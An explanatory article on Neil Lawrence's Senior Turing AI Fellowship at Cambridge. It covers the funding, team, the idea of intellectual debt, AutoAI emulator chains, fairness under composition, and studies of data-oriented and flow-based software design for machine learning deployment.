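# Neil Lawrence's Turing AI Fellowship on Machine Learning Systems Design and Deployment

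## The award, the people and the problem they took on

Neil Lawrence's Senior Turing AI Fellowship is a British research award for work on how machine learning behaves once people depend on it. In machine learning, a program, usually called a model, picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The UK government announced the award on 24 October 2019, shortly after Lawrence took up a professorship at the University of Cambridge. The project's title was "Innovation to Deployment: Machine Learning Systems Design".

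In the fellowship's title, deployment means putting a model into use for its intended audience, then monitoring and updating it. A machine learning system is software in which one or more trained models work with other components to produce a decision or a service. In a fraud check on a card payment, for example, a model scores the payment for risk, while other software fetches the customer's history and decides whether to block the card.

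The announcement, *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare*, briefly set out Lawrence's aims. He would study the whole pipeline, from acquiring data to making a decision. He proposed continuously monitoring deployed systems for performance (whether the outputs are still accurate), interpretability (whether a person can work out why the system produced them) and fairness (whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others). He also planned to examine whether the data is available, how good it is, and whether its use is ethical. These aims are broad and come with no milestones or promised products, which is normal for a press release but makes it harder to judge afterwards whether the fellowship succeeded.

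Lawrence was the only senior fellow among the first five. Tim Dodwell at Exeter worked on virtual testing of aircraft, Maria Liakata at Warwick on detecting changes in mental health from people's language, and Anna Scaife at Manchester on radio astronomy. Yarin Gal at Oxford, whose subject came closest to Lawrence's, planned public competitions to produce safer and more robust AI tools. The scheme has since grown to thirty fellows. Lawrence is still the only one with "Senior" in the title on the list in the UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, updated in February 2025.

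### The money and the dates

The first five fellows received £8.5 million between them. The government put up a further £37.5 million for later rounds, making up the £46 million usually quoted for the scheme. UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research* traces that money to the 2018 budget, which followed a government review of the British AI industry. The fellowships were part of the skills package in the AI Sector Deal, an April 2018 agreement between government and industry. They were a small item in that October day's news, which mostly concerned £370 million for new PhD places.

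The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, delivered the first round of the scheme in 2019 with two partners, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then a government unit, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. The resulting papers credit the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the councils inside UKRI. *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Lawrence co-wrote, acknowledges funding from EPSRC and the Turing Institute under grant EP/V030302/1.

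At least three of the first five fellows shared that grant number, so it can't by itself show what Lawrence's fellowship paid for. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022) cites it for Liakata's fellowship, and *Combining astrophysical datasets with CRUMB* (2023), a paper from Scaife's group, cites it too. A search for the number will return work on mental health and galaxies as well as software design, and any sum recorded against it could cover several people's research.

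The announcement gives only the combined total of £8.5 million. An even split would be £1.7 million each, but a senior fellowship may well have cost more than the others, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

The dates are also approximate. A UK Government summary of the scheme, last updated in January 2024, gives the fellows' term as five years. Lawrence's would have ended in October 2024 if it began when it was announced, but grants often start some months after the announcement, and extensions are common. The biography on Lawrence's website still listed the fellowship in the present tense in September 2026, which could mean that the fellowship was extended or that the biography is out of date.

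### Lawrence and the team

Lawrence took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked as a field engineer on North Sea oil rigs before completing a PhD at Cambridge in 2000. He then spent most of the next sixteen years at the universities of Sheffield and Manchester. In 2016 he joined Amazon as a director of machine learning and spent three years deploying models in Prime Air (the company's drone delivery project), the voice assistant Alexa and the supply chain. He started at Cambridge on 1 October 2019 as the university's first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning.

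According to Lawrence's biography at ai@cam, the Cambridge AI programme he leads, the fellowship funds research that grew out of the experience of deploying machine learning in Africa, where "end-to-end" solutions are normally required. A researcher at a large technology company can usually rely on other teams to collect the data, store it and act on the prediction. Without those teams, the researcher has to think about every step. Much of this experience came through Data Science Africa, which Lawrence helped to found. It runs a yearly workshop and summer school with partners including Makerere University in Uganda and UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data innovation initiative. When Lawrence explains the problem to an audience, however, his examples draw a good deal on Amazon.

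At Cambridge the work was called AutoAI, Lawrence's term for automating the upkeep of whole machine learning systems. In his notes for a talk, *AutoAI*, he calls it "the subject of my Turing Fellowship". The programme's description at ML@CL, his research group in the Computer Laboratory, repeats the government announcement's phrase about the pipeline almost word for word.

The group's ML@CL page on AI deployment lists eleven people, and the publications give a fair idea of who did what:

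- Andrei Paleyes, a PhD student, studied why companies struggle to put models into use, and tested other ways of building the software around them.
- Christian Cabrera, a research associate, led the survey of real-world systems and worked on software that adapts itself.
- Pierre Thodoroff, also a PhD student, worked on models that must act within a time limit, and on choosing which simulations of ice sheets are worth running.
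- Diana Robinson, another PhD student, looked at whether people who are not programmers could create software by stating what they need from it.
- Jessica Montgomery, executive director of Cambridge's Accelerate Science programme, worked on the policy side. With Lawrence and Morine Amutorine, a Data Science Africa fellow at UN Global Pulse, she wrote about data sharing in Africa during the Covid-19 pandemic.

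Being on this list does not show that the fellowship paid someone's salary. The acknowledgement in the survey by Cabrera and colleagues is stronger evidence of funding, since it credits the grant for research by Cabrera, Paleyes, Thodoroff and Lawrence. But even for these four, it is unclear exactly which work the grant funded. *An Empirical Evaluation of Flow Based Programming* (Paleyes, Cabrera and Lawrence, 2022) addresses a central question of the project, and ML@CL lists it under AutoAI, but the paper has no funding credit.

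Lawrence is also co-founder and chief scientist of the company Trent.AI. His biography mentions both the company and the fellowship but does not connect them.

### An automated buying system

In *AutoAI* Lawrence explains the technical problem using imaginary software that buys stock for a retailer. One component predicts how much of each product customers will want. Another predicts supply. A third uses both predictions and the cost of storage to set how much stock to hold. A fourth places the orders. The same pattern appears wherever software has to match supply to demand. A ride-sharing company predicts how many passengers and drivers there will be and tries to bring more drivers onto the road, and a cloud computing company does much the same with its data centres.

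The components can use different methods. The demand forecast might be a neural network, the stock decision a classical optimisation, and the supply forecast a simulation. But each uses another's output, so a mistake near the start of the chain can cause a wrong order at the end.

The older way to build such a system is to write everything as a single code base, often called a monolith. Large desktop programs were built this way, and Lawrence cites a figure of more than 30 million lines for Microsoft Office. Amazon's first website software, Obidos, was also a monolith. The company was finding it hard to maintain by the early 2000s and phased it out in 2006. A monolith's size makes it difficult to work with, and it also scales inefficiently. If only the demand forecast needs more computing power, engineers may still have to run more copies of the entire program.

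Amazon replaced Obidos with a service-oriented architecture, in which software is divided into separate services. Each service hides its data and inner workings and responds to requests through a fixed interface. (Microservices are the fine-grained form, and Paleyes and colleagues treat them as the standard way to build distributed software today.) In the buying system, the stock service would send the demand service a product and a date and get back a number. The people who work on the stock service don't have to know how the demand service calculated it.

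The gain is as much about people as about computers. In the 1970s the software engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later, partly because they all have to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Separation of concerns, splitting a large software task into smaller ones that different teams build and own, removes most of those conversations. *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, the abstract of another Lawrence talk, credits it with solving Brooks's problem. Each team gets a specification covering what its service must return, how quickly, and how often it may be unavailable. A team that meets its specification can rewrite everything behind the interface without asking anyone.

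A specification of this kind covers the form of an answer much better than its meaning. Suppose the demand forecast has run 10% too high for years, and the stock team has quietly learned to subtract 10%. The forecasting team then trains a better model that removes the bias. The forecasting service has improved by every measure that applies to that team, its interface has not changed, and no alarm goes off. But the stock service still subtracts 10%, so the shelves start to empty even though neither team has broken its specification.

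Ordinary software can fail in this way too, but trained models make it more likely because their behaviour depends on the data they receive and can change without anyone editing the code. According to Lawrence's biography, there is no standard way for a service to indicate that its output comes from a model. The stock team may therefore not know that the number it receives is a statistical estimate.

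Finding the fault afterwards is hard. Paleyes and colleagues give the example of a service, B, that sends a request to another service, A, and receives a reply. To study how A behaves, an engineer needs pairs of inputs and outputs, but the design doesn't guarantee that anyone recorded them. If A calls a third service, C, before replying, the engineer has to match each of B's requests to both A's reply and the right call to C, and the job grows with every added service. Some of the data will be in logs, but each team decides what to log and in what format. Paleyes and colleagues cite a 2013 account of Twitter by Jimmy Lin and Dmitriy Ryaboy, in which the services produced plenty of logs that were inconsistent, incomplete and difficult to parse.

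Lawrence concludes in *AutoAI* that separation of concerns "means no one is concerned about the overall system itself". Taken literally, this is too strong. Companies employ software architects and test several services together, and someone at the retailer would notice an empty warehouse. Paleyes and colleagues are more careful. They accept that team structures and conventions help to some extent, but argue that these scale poorly and tend to fail in the long term. The buying system is a made-up example, so it can show how a problem might end up with no team responsible for it, but not how often this happens in real companies.

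The weaker version of the claim seems logically right to me, and it is enough to motivate the project: a company can have an owner for every part of a system and still have nobody who can explain why the whole system placed a particular order. Lawrence borrowed the term "intellectual debt" for this condition. He planned to address it by connecting components differently, using data-oriented architecture, and by adding a second layer of models to monitor the first.

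## Intellectual debt and the plan to automate whole systems

Intellectual debt builds up when people rely on an answer that works without knowing why it works. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, coined the term. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) gives the example of aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897, although nobody explained how it works until 1995. He argues that machine learning follows the same pattern, because a model can predict well without anyone knowing why its predictions are right.

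Technical debt is the accumulated difficulty of maintaining a software system. It often comes from hasty changes that meet an immediate need but make later changes harder. Zittrain gives the example of the Royal Bank of Scotland, where a routine patch to the payment software in 2012 left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or check their balances. The problem lasted for days while the bank looked for the cause.

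A company can have intellectual debt without much technical debt, or the reverse. Its engineers might retrain a fraud model every week without trouble, yet be unable to tell a customer why it blocked her card. An old payroll program might follow rules that any accountant could explain and still be very hard to change.

Lawrence took up Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" a few months after the government announced the fellowship. In a February 2020 talk, *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer* (Lawrence, 2020), he recalls describing his research problem to Bill Thompson, who said it sounded like Zittrain's idea. Lawrence defines technical debt as the inability to maintain a complex software system, and intellectual debt as the inability to explain it.

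### Models or systems?

Lawrence reads Zittrain as tracing intellectual debt to individual models that nobody can interpret. He thinks a competent team can deal with such a model if it knows what decision the model is for. The team can approximate the model near a particular case with a simple weighted sum to see which inputs mattered most. It can change one input, such as an applicant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. It can also assemble data specifically to test accuracy or fairness. Lawrence calls the continued use of such checks after deployment "progression testing". He counts neglecting them mostly as technical debt, because it is a maintenance problem.

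Lawrence thinks the lasting problem is how components interact once people have forgotten what each was for. One team may carefully check that its model is fair for one task, and then another team may use the same service for something else. Lawrence calls this "the death of the programmer", after the literary essay "The Death of the Author". Companies often cope by relying on a veteran engineer who remembers how everything fits together, whom he nicknames Lancelot. Soon no change is safe without Lancelot's approval, and he becomes overloaded and loses track too.

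*Auto AI* (Lawrence, 2021) describes a version of this that Lawrence saw at Amazon and called the "L4 to Q4 problem". A new graduate engineer (level 4 in Amazon's grades) makes a harmful change to the code, and the company discovers it only when the fourth-quarter results come out. Lawrence gives no figures for how often this happened.

The disagreement is smaller than Lawrence suggests, because Zittrain worries about interactions too. He describes two booksellers who both offered a used book about flies on Amazon in 2011. One seller kept its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other kept its price at 127.059% of the first's. The rules probably involved no machine learning, and each makes some sense alone. Together they raised the price by about 27% per round, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million.

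A more useful difference is that Zittrain's booksellers were separate businesses, while Lawrence mostly discusses software inside one organisation. Zittrain points out that intellectual debt can build up between systems with no formal connection. Lawrence's remedies need someone with authority over all the parts, such as a manager who could order every team to record its data in the same way, so they would have done little for the booksellers.

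Lawrence may also be too confident about single models. A simple approximation is accurate only near the case it was fitted to, and a test set covers only what somebody thought to include. Zittrain cites MIT students who made invisible changes to a photo of a cat that caused Google's image classifier to label it guacamole. Lawrence's proviso about knowing the purpose of the decision is also harder to satisfy for a general-purpose language model, which people use for thousands of tasks.

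### Fair parts, unfair whole

In *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, Lawrence argues that a system can be unfair even if every model in it is fair. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank lends only to people who pass two checks, one on income and one on spending. Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, and each check passes 50 people from each group. In group A, the same 50 people pass both checks, so 50 get loans. In group B, the two results are independent, so half of the 50 who pass the first check also pass the second, and only 25 get loans.

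One common measure of fairness divides one group's success rate by the other's. *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning* (Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2023) uses a standard threshold that accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. Each of the bank's checks scores a perfect 1, but its lending scores 0.5.

If the bank instead lends to anyone who passes at least one check, 50 people in group A and 75 in group B get loans, so the same two checks now favour group B. The bank therefore can't predict from the checks' separate pass rates which group its lending will favour, however carefully it measures them.

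Before the fellowship began, Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) had shown formally that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily combine into a fair system. They mainly studied individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, but they also found cases where measures of fairness between groups mislead. Engineers can also sometimes build a fair system from parts that look unfair. If the first check passed everyone in group A and half of group B, and the second passed half of group A and everyone in group B, 50 people from each group would get loans. Dwork and Ilvento also give general methods for combining components fairly.

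The bank could find its problem by counting the loans made to each group. It would need data on each applicant's group and an employee assigned to review the final decisions. Equal lending rates are also a crude standard, since they don't account for whether people can repay. Dwork and Ilvento's results concern fairness, so they don't settle Lawrence's parallel claim that explainable parts can make an unexplainable whole.

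### From AutoML to AutoAI

AutoML automates the building of a single model. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes it as a search for the best-performing model for a given task, dataset and measure of success. In the automated buying system, AutoML could train many demand-forecasting models and keep the most accurate. But this would automate the step that emptied the shelves, because the stock team kept subtracting its 10% after the forecast became more accurate.

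AutoAI, in Lawrence's sense, would monitor, redeploy and redesign the whole chain. The IBM paper *AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) instead uses "AutoAI" as another word for AutoML.

Lawrence's plan starts with emulators. An emulator is a fast statistical model of another model or simulation, and its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. He writes a component of the system as p(y_i | y_j), the probability of its outputs y_i given its inputs y_j. For the component that places orders, y_j might be the demand forecast and y_i the size of the order. The exact probabilities may be impossible to calculate, so engineers would fit an emulator, s(y_i | y_j), to examples of the component's inputs and outputs. Where the emulator's uncertainty is too high, they can run the original component.

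Lawrence's usual tool for this is the Gaussian process, which fits a curve to data, with error bars that are narrow near the data and wider further away.

The next step is to chain the emulators together, which Lawrence calls deep emulation. If the first component turns y_1 into y_2 and the second turns y_2 into y_3, then:

s(y_3 | y_1) = ∫ s(y_3 | y_2) s(y_2 | y_1) dy_2

The calculation weights each possible value of the middle quantity by its probability, so the uncertainty from the first component carries through to the last.

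Chaining may also help with sudden jumps, which are common in software. For example, a rule might be to order nothing until stock falls below a threshold, then order a full lorry load. *AutoAI* shows a single Gaussian process smoothing over such a step and putting large error bars around it. A stack of Gaussian processes, known as a deep Gaussian process, can represent a wider range of behaviour. Lawrence and Andreas Damianou published on deep Gaussian processes in 2013, well before the fellowship.

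In a constructed example with two components, the first forecasts demand with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. The second orders 1.2 times the demand, and its emulator has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The mean order is 120. The forecast contributes 1.2² × 10² = 144 to the variance and the emulator contributes 5² = 25, so the total variance is 169 and the standard deviation is 13. About 85% of the variance comes from the forecast, so an engineer who wants more predictable orders should start with the forecast.

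The chain can also help locate a fault. Suppose the system orders 150 units one day, which is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and worth investigating. If the demand forecast that day was 125, the ordering component ordered what its emulator predicts, and the engineer should look at the forecast. If the forecast was 105, the emulator predicts an order of 126, give or take 5, so the fault is probably in the ordering component. This works only if someone recorded the forecast that the ordering component received.

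Engineers could use the same chain to compare designs before building them. If a cheaper forecast had a standard deviation of 12, the standard deviation of orders would rise to about 15, and the company could decide whether the saving justified the extra variation. Lawrence calls the general version of this approach Bayesian system optimisation. It extends Bayesian optimisation, in which an emulator of the results so far guides the choice of what to try next. The search could cover different ways of dividing a task into components as well as the settings of each component.

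Real systems are more complicated than this example. If a public holiday makes both the forecast and the ordering emulator less accurate, their errors are no longer independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard deviation of orders would be about 15 instead of 13. Orders can also affect future data, because a shop can't record sales of a product that is out of stock.

Lawrence calls the full plan "highly ambitious". He expected benefits along the way, starting with automatic monitoring of accuracy and fairness and with AutoML applied to one component at a time. In another talk, *FIT Machine Learning Systems* (fair, interpretable and transparent), he credits the fellowship with sponsoring this work.

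### Two studies of single components

The group's published studies tested parts of this plan. In the first, *Multi-fidelity experimental design for ice-sheet simulation* (2023), Thodoroff, Arthern and colleagues wanted to use WAVI, a simulator of the Antarctic ice sheet, to predict how much one part of West Antarctica would add to sea levels over 100 years. A run on a 5 km grid can take a week and needs about ten times as much computation as a run on a 10 km grid. They studied when the 10 km runs are useful.

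They fitted a Gaussian process to runs with different melt rates, melting formulas and grid sizes. For each possible next run, they calculated how much it would reduce the uncertainty about high-resolution results, and divided that by the computation it required. If a fine run needs ten times as much computation as a coarse one, the coarse run is the better choice when it removes more than a tenth as much uncertainty. The method also favours coarse runs early on, because they help to show how closely the two resolutions agree.

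The answer depended on one setting in the simulator. When WAVI allowed melting in grid cells that were only partly afloat, the coarse runs were informative and gave much more information for the computation they required. When it did not, the coarse runs were poor guides to the fine ones, and the method selected the fine grid. This result is sensible, and a useful warning against assuming that a coarse simulation is always a good guide to a fine one. But the group used existing runs, and illustrated the method with an emulator fitted to only six of them. They left the comparison with rival methods for later, so the study shows potential savings in computation without measuring any. Thodoroff acknowledges funding from the AutoAI project.

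In the second study, Ficiu and colleagues examined accuracy, privacy and fairness, three objectives where improving one often makes another worse. They measured privacy by epsilon, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model; lower values mean stronger protection. They measured fairness by the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, where zero is ideal. Earlier researchers generally fixed the privacy and fairness levels in advance and then measured accuracy. Ficiu and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation to search for the whole set of best compromises, those where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

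They tried this on two standard datasets, Adult (census records) and MEPS (a US survey of medical spending). The search ran for 250 rounds after 16 random starting points. They compared it with 256 settings spread over a regular grid and 300 chosen at random. Bayesian optimisation found a better set of compromises on both datasets, and was already ahead after about 100 settings. These are some of the compromises it found:

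| Dataset | Epsilon | Fairness gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.3899 | 5.15 | 80.75% |
| Adult | 0.0645 | 5.52 | 80.50% |
| MEPS | 0.4424 | 1.61 | 84.46% |
| MEPS | 0.2546 | 1.78 | 84.72% |

On the Adult dataset, giving up a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy and a little fairness cuts epsilon by a factor of six. Most organisations would probably accept that trade-off, but they might never find it if they fixed their limits in advance.

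When the group used their software to repeat earlier experiments, one result differed notably. A previous team had reported 83% accuracy on Adult for a model that was both private and fair, but Ficiu and colleagues got 74%, compared with 85% for a model with neither protection. They point out that other research also finds that privacy protection reduces accuracy. Their search has the practical drawback of running one step at a time, whereas a company with plenty of computers could try hundreds of random settings at once.

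Both studies used Gaussian processes to decide what to try next, which is a central part of AutoAI. But one emulated a single simulator and the other tuned one model at a time. Deep emulation requires passing uncertainty between components, which neither study did.

### The shadow system

Cabrera and colleagues described the larger goal in 2023 as a "shadow system", a network of emulators, one for each component of the real software. It would run alongside the software, measure how far the software's behaviour had drifted from its design, and estimate the effects of proposed changes. It would need access to the data passing between components, which is one reason the group is interested in data-oriented architecture.

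They wrote that two lines of research were needed to take the idea beyond "a mere concept". The first is a way to fit emulators to software components automatically, since existing work mostly tunes system settings and does not scale well. The second is better mathematics for combining emulators so that uncertainty passes efficiently between them. Ordinary software makes this harder because few interfaces let one program pass another the uncertainty in a number.

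Four years after the award, the central piece of AutoAI was still a proposal, and there has been little sign of it since. The publications that ML@CL lists for its AutoAI Programme include later work on causality, software requirements and large language models, but none of their titles mentions a shadow system or a network of emulators. The titles also don't mention the tool that Lawrence proposed in 2020, which was to combine two packages from his time at Amazon: Emukit, which builds emulators, and Milan, a programming language that tracks data between services. Titles are weak evidence, and some of this work could be under way but unpublished. However, a working shadow system would be the programme's main result, so I would expect the group to advertise it.

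### Agents, and too many questions

Lawrence has since applied intellectual debt to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. His lecture *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, which cites his 2024 book *The Atomic Human*, treats the debt as a failure of accountability. An organisation may no longer be able to explain why it made a decision, how the decision came about or how to change the process safely. Lawrence asks in the lecture who can explain, stop or override the automation when it goes wrong.

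His "breadcrumbs" rule is that people should write down what they intend before an agent starts building, and keep a record of decisions that they can later check and undo. If nobody can answer "what changed, why, and who approved it?", the organisation is accumulating intellectual debt. He also wants a person to check at fixed points that the work still matches the original intention.

This is good advice and much easier to adopt than a network of emulators. It would have helped with the L4 to Q4 problem, since a record of changes at least gives investigators a list of possible causes. But a record of who approved each change does not explain how a hundred approved changes behave together. Human checks are also harder to keep up when agents work quickly, and a tired reviewer may approve almost anything. The lecture reports no test of the rule, so it is hard to say how well it works under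 those conditions.

Lawrence himself raises a deeper difficulty with the emulator plan, which is that the number of possible questions about a system grows exponentially with its size. In each question, every recorded quantity is either something to predict, something already known or something to ignore. For n quantities, that gives 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ questions with at least one thing to predict. Ten quantities allow 58,025 questions, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. At present, engineers usually design each emulator for one specific question, and no company could design one for every question.

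Lawrence proposes building emulators automatically when someone needs them, reusing earlier ones where possible. Chaining should help a great deal, because a system with twenty components needs only twenty basic emulators, which software could combine to suit different questions. But this depends on the combined answers being accurate, and Cabrera and colleagues listed the mathematics for that as missing.

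A company could also get much of the benefit by monitoring a few important questions, such as lending rates by group or the size of orders, instead of answering billions. But the worst faults may be ones nobody thought to ask about. Zittrain describes the same problem with medicines, where the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially as new drugs appear. He writes that people discover the interactions once the drugs are on the market and "bad things start happening".

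## Why deployments fail, and whether a different software design helps

Much of the group's evidence on why deployments fail comes from other people's projects. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022; first version 2020) reviews published accounts of organisations putting models into use. Its funding is clearer than that of most of the group's papers, because Paleyes and Lawrence thank "a Senior AI Fellowship" from the Turing Institute and UKRI, which can only be Lawrence's.

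The survey divides a project into four stages and finds reports of trouble in all of them:

- **Data management** covers collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Atlanta's fire department has a system, Firebird, that helps it choose which buildings to inspect first. The developers had to join 12 datasets, including past fires, business licences and households, by matching addresses with different spellings and formats. This took a lot of time.
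- **Model learning** means choosing and training a model. Airbnb's search team started with a complex neural network and failed several times to deploy it. The team then switched to a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units, which worked reasonably well.
- **Model verification** means checking that the model meets its requirements. After deploying 150 models, Booking.com found that a better-performing model did not necessarily bring in more business.
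- **Model deployment** covers connecting the model to other software, monitoring it and updating it. Developers of an early intervention system for two US police departments had to write their own monitoring checks, because standard tools didn't fit the problem.

Ethics, law, users' trust and security can cause problems at any stage. For example, medical staff were sceptical of Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, because earlier systems had failed. The team therefore involved clinicians early and set out who was accountable. They concluded that explaining a model has only a limited effect on trust.

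These cases show that the problems occur, but not how often. Paleyes and colleagues did no interviews, and they chose not to rank the problems because severity depends on the business and the team. They found that companies publish few accounts of deployment, and failed projects are probably the least likely to be written up. The survey predates the rapid spread of products built on large language models, so it is a poor guide to problems specific to those products.

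Data-oriented architecture appears near the end of the survey as one of several possible remedies. Its shared record would have helped with Twitter's scattered logs but done little for Firebird, whose developers had to reconcile records with addresses in different formats.

### One order, two designs

Lawrence was already working on data-oriented architecture before the fellowship, with Tom Diethe and others. Cabrera and colleagues define it by three principles:

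- **Data comes first.** Components communicate by reading and writing shared data, which keeps a history of the system's past states.
- **Decentralisation.** Components store and process data locally where they can, then turn to nearby machines, and use central servers as a fallback.
- **Openness.** Components act independently, exchange messages in an agreed form, and can join or leave without a central controller.

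The first principle matters most for intellectual debt, as the buying system illustrates. Customers want 100 kettles a week. The old forecast was 110, and the stock team habitually subtracted a tenth, so the order was 99. When the forecasting team removes its 10% bias, the forecast falls to 100.

In the service-oriented design, the ordering service queries the stock service for the number of kettles to buy. The stock service requests a forecast from the demand service, receives 100, subtracts a tenth and returns 90, which the ordering service then buys. An engineer investigating the empty shelf can find that order, but the responses that led to it may be recorded only in two other teams' logs, if at all.

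In the data-oriented design, the demand component writes 100 to a stream of forecasts, a running record that other components can read. The stock component reads the forecast and writes 90 to a stream of stock decisions. The ordering component reads that decision and buys 90 kettles. The streams still hold last week's 110 and 99, so the engineer can see that the forecast changed but the stock component subtracted a tenth both weeks.

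The streams make the cause much quicker to find, but they don't prevent the empty shelf or reveal why somebody decided to subtract a tenth. A company could also keep its services and add tracing tools that follow each request. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* that such tools rely on strong assumptions about the system and can't guarantee a complete picture. The objection is fair, but an incomplete trace may be good enough for many faults, and adding tracing is far cheaper than rebuilding the software.

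### What 45 real systems do

Cabrera and colleagues wanted to know how far deployed systems already follow the three principles. They searched six scientific databases and had 34,932 papers after removing duplicates and incomplete records. Automatic filters reduced these to 5,559. One researcher then picked 101 by hand, and a search of papers citing those added two more. Two researchers read the 103 in full and kept 45.

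They split the principles into nine parts and judged whether each system followed each part fully, partly or not at all. The table combines the last two parts, asynchronous working and an agreed message format, because their results are mostly the same.

| Part of the design | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data drives the system | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Components share a data model | 27 | 6 | 12 |
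| Components interact only through data | 15 | 7 | 23 |
| Data storage is local | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| Processing is local | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Machines cooperate directly | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| Components can join independently | 10 | 21 | 14 |
| Components work asynchronously, with agreed messages | 11 | 22 | 12 |

The result in the first row was inevitable because every system in the survey uses machine learning. Only four systems follow all nine parts, although Cabrera and colleagues describe eight as following "all or most" of the principles. One of the four is Breakthrough Listen, which searches telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence and handles about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. Engineers handling that much data have good reasons to spread it across many machines, whether or not they care about explaining decisions.

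Only one of the 45 systems, a robot platform for care and security work, used its shared data for monitoring. Many of the others had the records but apparently did not use them this way. This is disappointing for the group, which expects easier monitoring to be one of the design's main benefits.

The adoption figures can't show that the design works better, because Cabrera and colleagues did not compare these systems with similar ones built as services. Most of the original papers never mention data-oriented architecture, so Cabrera and colleagues had to interpret which of the engineers' choices followed its principles. The engineers had made those choices for their own reasons. The final selection criteria were also based partly on the principles, so the 45 systems may follow them more closely than deployed systems in general. Even so, most of the 45 store their data centrally, and Cabrera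 and colleagues accept that cloud platforms meet most current needs well.

They also acknowledge the design's drawbacks. In a system that anyone can join, a malicious component might read private data or corrupt the shared record. Some forms of encryption let components compute on data without seeing it, but these are often too slow for small devices. Engineers have no standard guide to choosing between streams, databases and message queues, and they have much less experience running such systems than running services.

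ML@CL's project page for this work describes the survey as a first step, to be followed by software tools for each principle. The papers listed there include experiments and demonstrations, but no title mentions a finished set of tools.

### A direct comparison

Paleyes, Cabrera and Lawrence compared the two designs directly in their 2022 experiment on flow-based programming. In this style, which J.P. Morrison developed in the 1970s, a program is a network of separate processes joined by data connections. The connections are defined outside the processes, so the program's structure shows where its data goes.

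The group wrote four small applications. One matched passengers to drivers and estimated waiting times, another was a blogging site with a program that generated posts, a third processed insurance claims, and the fourth built film playlists. The group built each application both as services and as a flow-based program, in three stages: a basic version, a version that also collected data, and a version that used the data, usually through a trained model. This made 24 programs.

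At each stage they measured how much the code grew and how many components they had to add or change. They also calculated a maintainability score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and a measure of how hard the code is for a person to follow.

| Measure | Adding data collection | Adding the model or other data-driven feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code growth | Services grew by the same amount or less | Flow-based programs grew less in three of four applications |
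| Maintainability | Flow-based programs lost more points in all four | Flow-based programs lost 1 to 4 points; two service versions lost 4 and 5 |
| Difficulty of following the code | Flow-based code was easier in all four, with half the complexity or less in three | Flow-based code was still easier |
| Components added or changed | Fewer in flow-based programs in all four | Fewer in flow-based programs in all four |

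Flow-based programming did worse on two of the four measures at the data collection stage, which it was supposed to make easier. To assemble a dataset, the programmers had to write extra code that went through the network of connections. The programs averaged only 314 lines, so this code made the scores much worse. Paleyes and colleagues recommend building a reusable tool that could do the same job.

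The advantage of the flow-based design was clearer at the last stage. It only required connecting the model to the right streams, while the service version required changes to both the services and the code that fetched data for them. For insurance claims, the difference in code growth between the two designs was 15%.

Paleyes and colleagues had expected flow-based programming to be "a clearly better choice", and they deserve credit for publishing a mixed result. But the test leaves out much of what matters in a large company. The same small group wrote both versions of each program, so nobody had to track down another team's data or work out what it meant. They ran no trial in a live business, because running two complete systems would cost too much, and they did not measure speed, security or resilience. The experiment gives a modest reason to try flow-based programming on a new project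 that depends heavily on data, but much less reason to rewrite a large system that already works.

### Finding faults and predicting changes

Paleyes, Guo and colleagues point out that the map of connections can also serve as a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities directly affect which others. Researchers usually have to work out such a graph from data or expert knowledge, and often get it wrong, whereas a flow-based program supplies one automatically.

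For the kettles, let f be the forecast, s the stock decision and o the order. The graph runs from f to s to o, so the probability of any combination of the three is:

p(f, s, o) = p(f) p(s | f) p(o | s)

Each term describes one component, and engineers can estimate it from the recorded data. To predict the effect of a new forecasting model, they replace p(f) with the new model's distribution, q(f), and keep the other terms the same. In the records, the stock component subtracts a tenth from the forecast, so a forecast of 100 leads to an order of 90. The company would therefore learn about the empty shelf before releasing the model.

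Paleyes, Guo and colleagues use almost the same example, in which a data scientist at a fictional coffee retailer worries that other services have adapted to the old forecast. They argue that an estimate from past records could replace some expensive experiments on live customers, but they don't test this. In a 2024 conference poster, *Can causality accelerate experimentation in software systems?*, Paleyes, Li and Lawrence present the same idea as a cheaper way to experiment and an extra safeguard against harmful updates. The estimate requires records of how the stock component responds to forecasts near the new one. It will also be wrong if the stock team notices the change and drops its correction.

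The group has tested a method for the reverse problem, finding the cause of a change that has already happened. It compares data from before and after the change, works backwards from the output, and scores each data stream using Shapley values. These divide a total among several causes by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes can be added.

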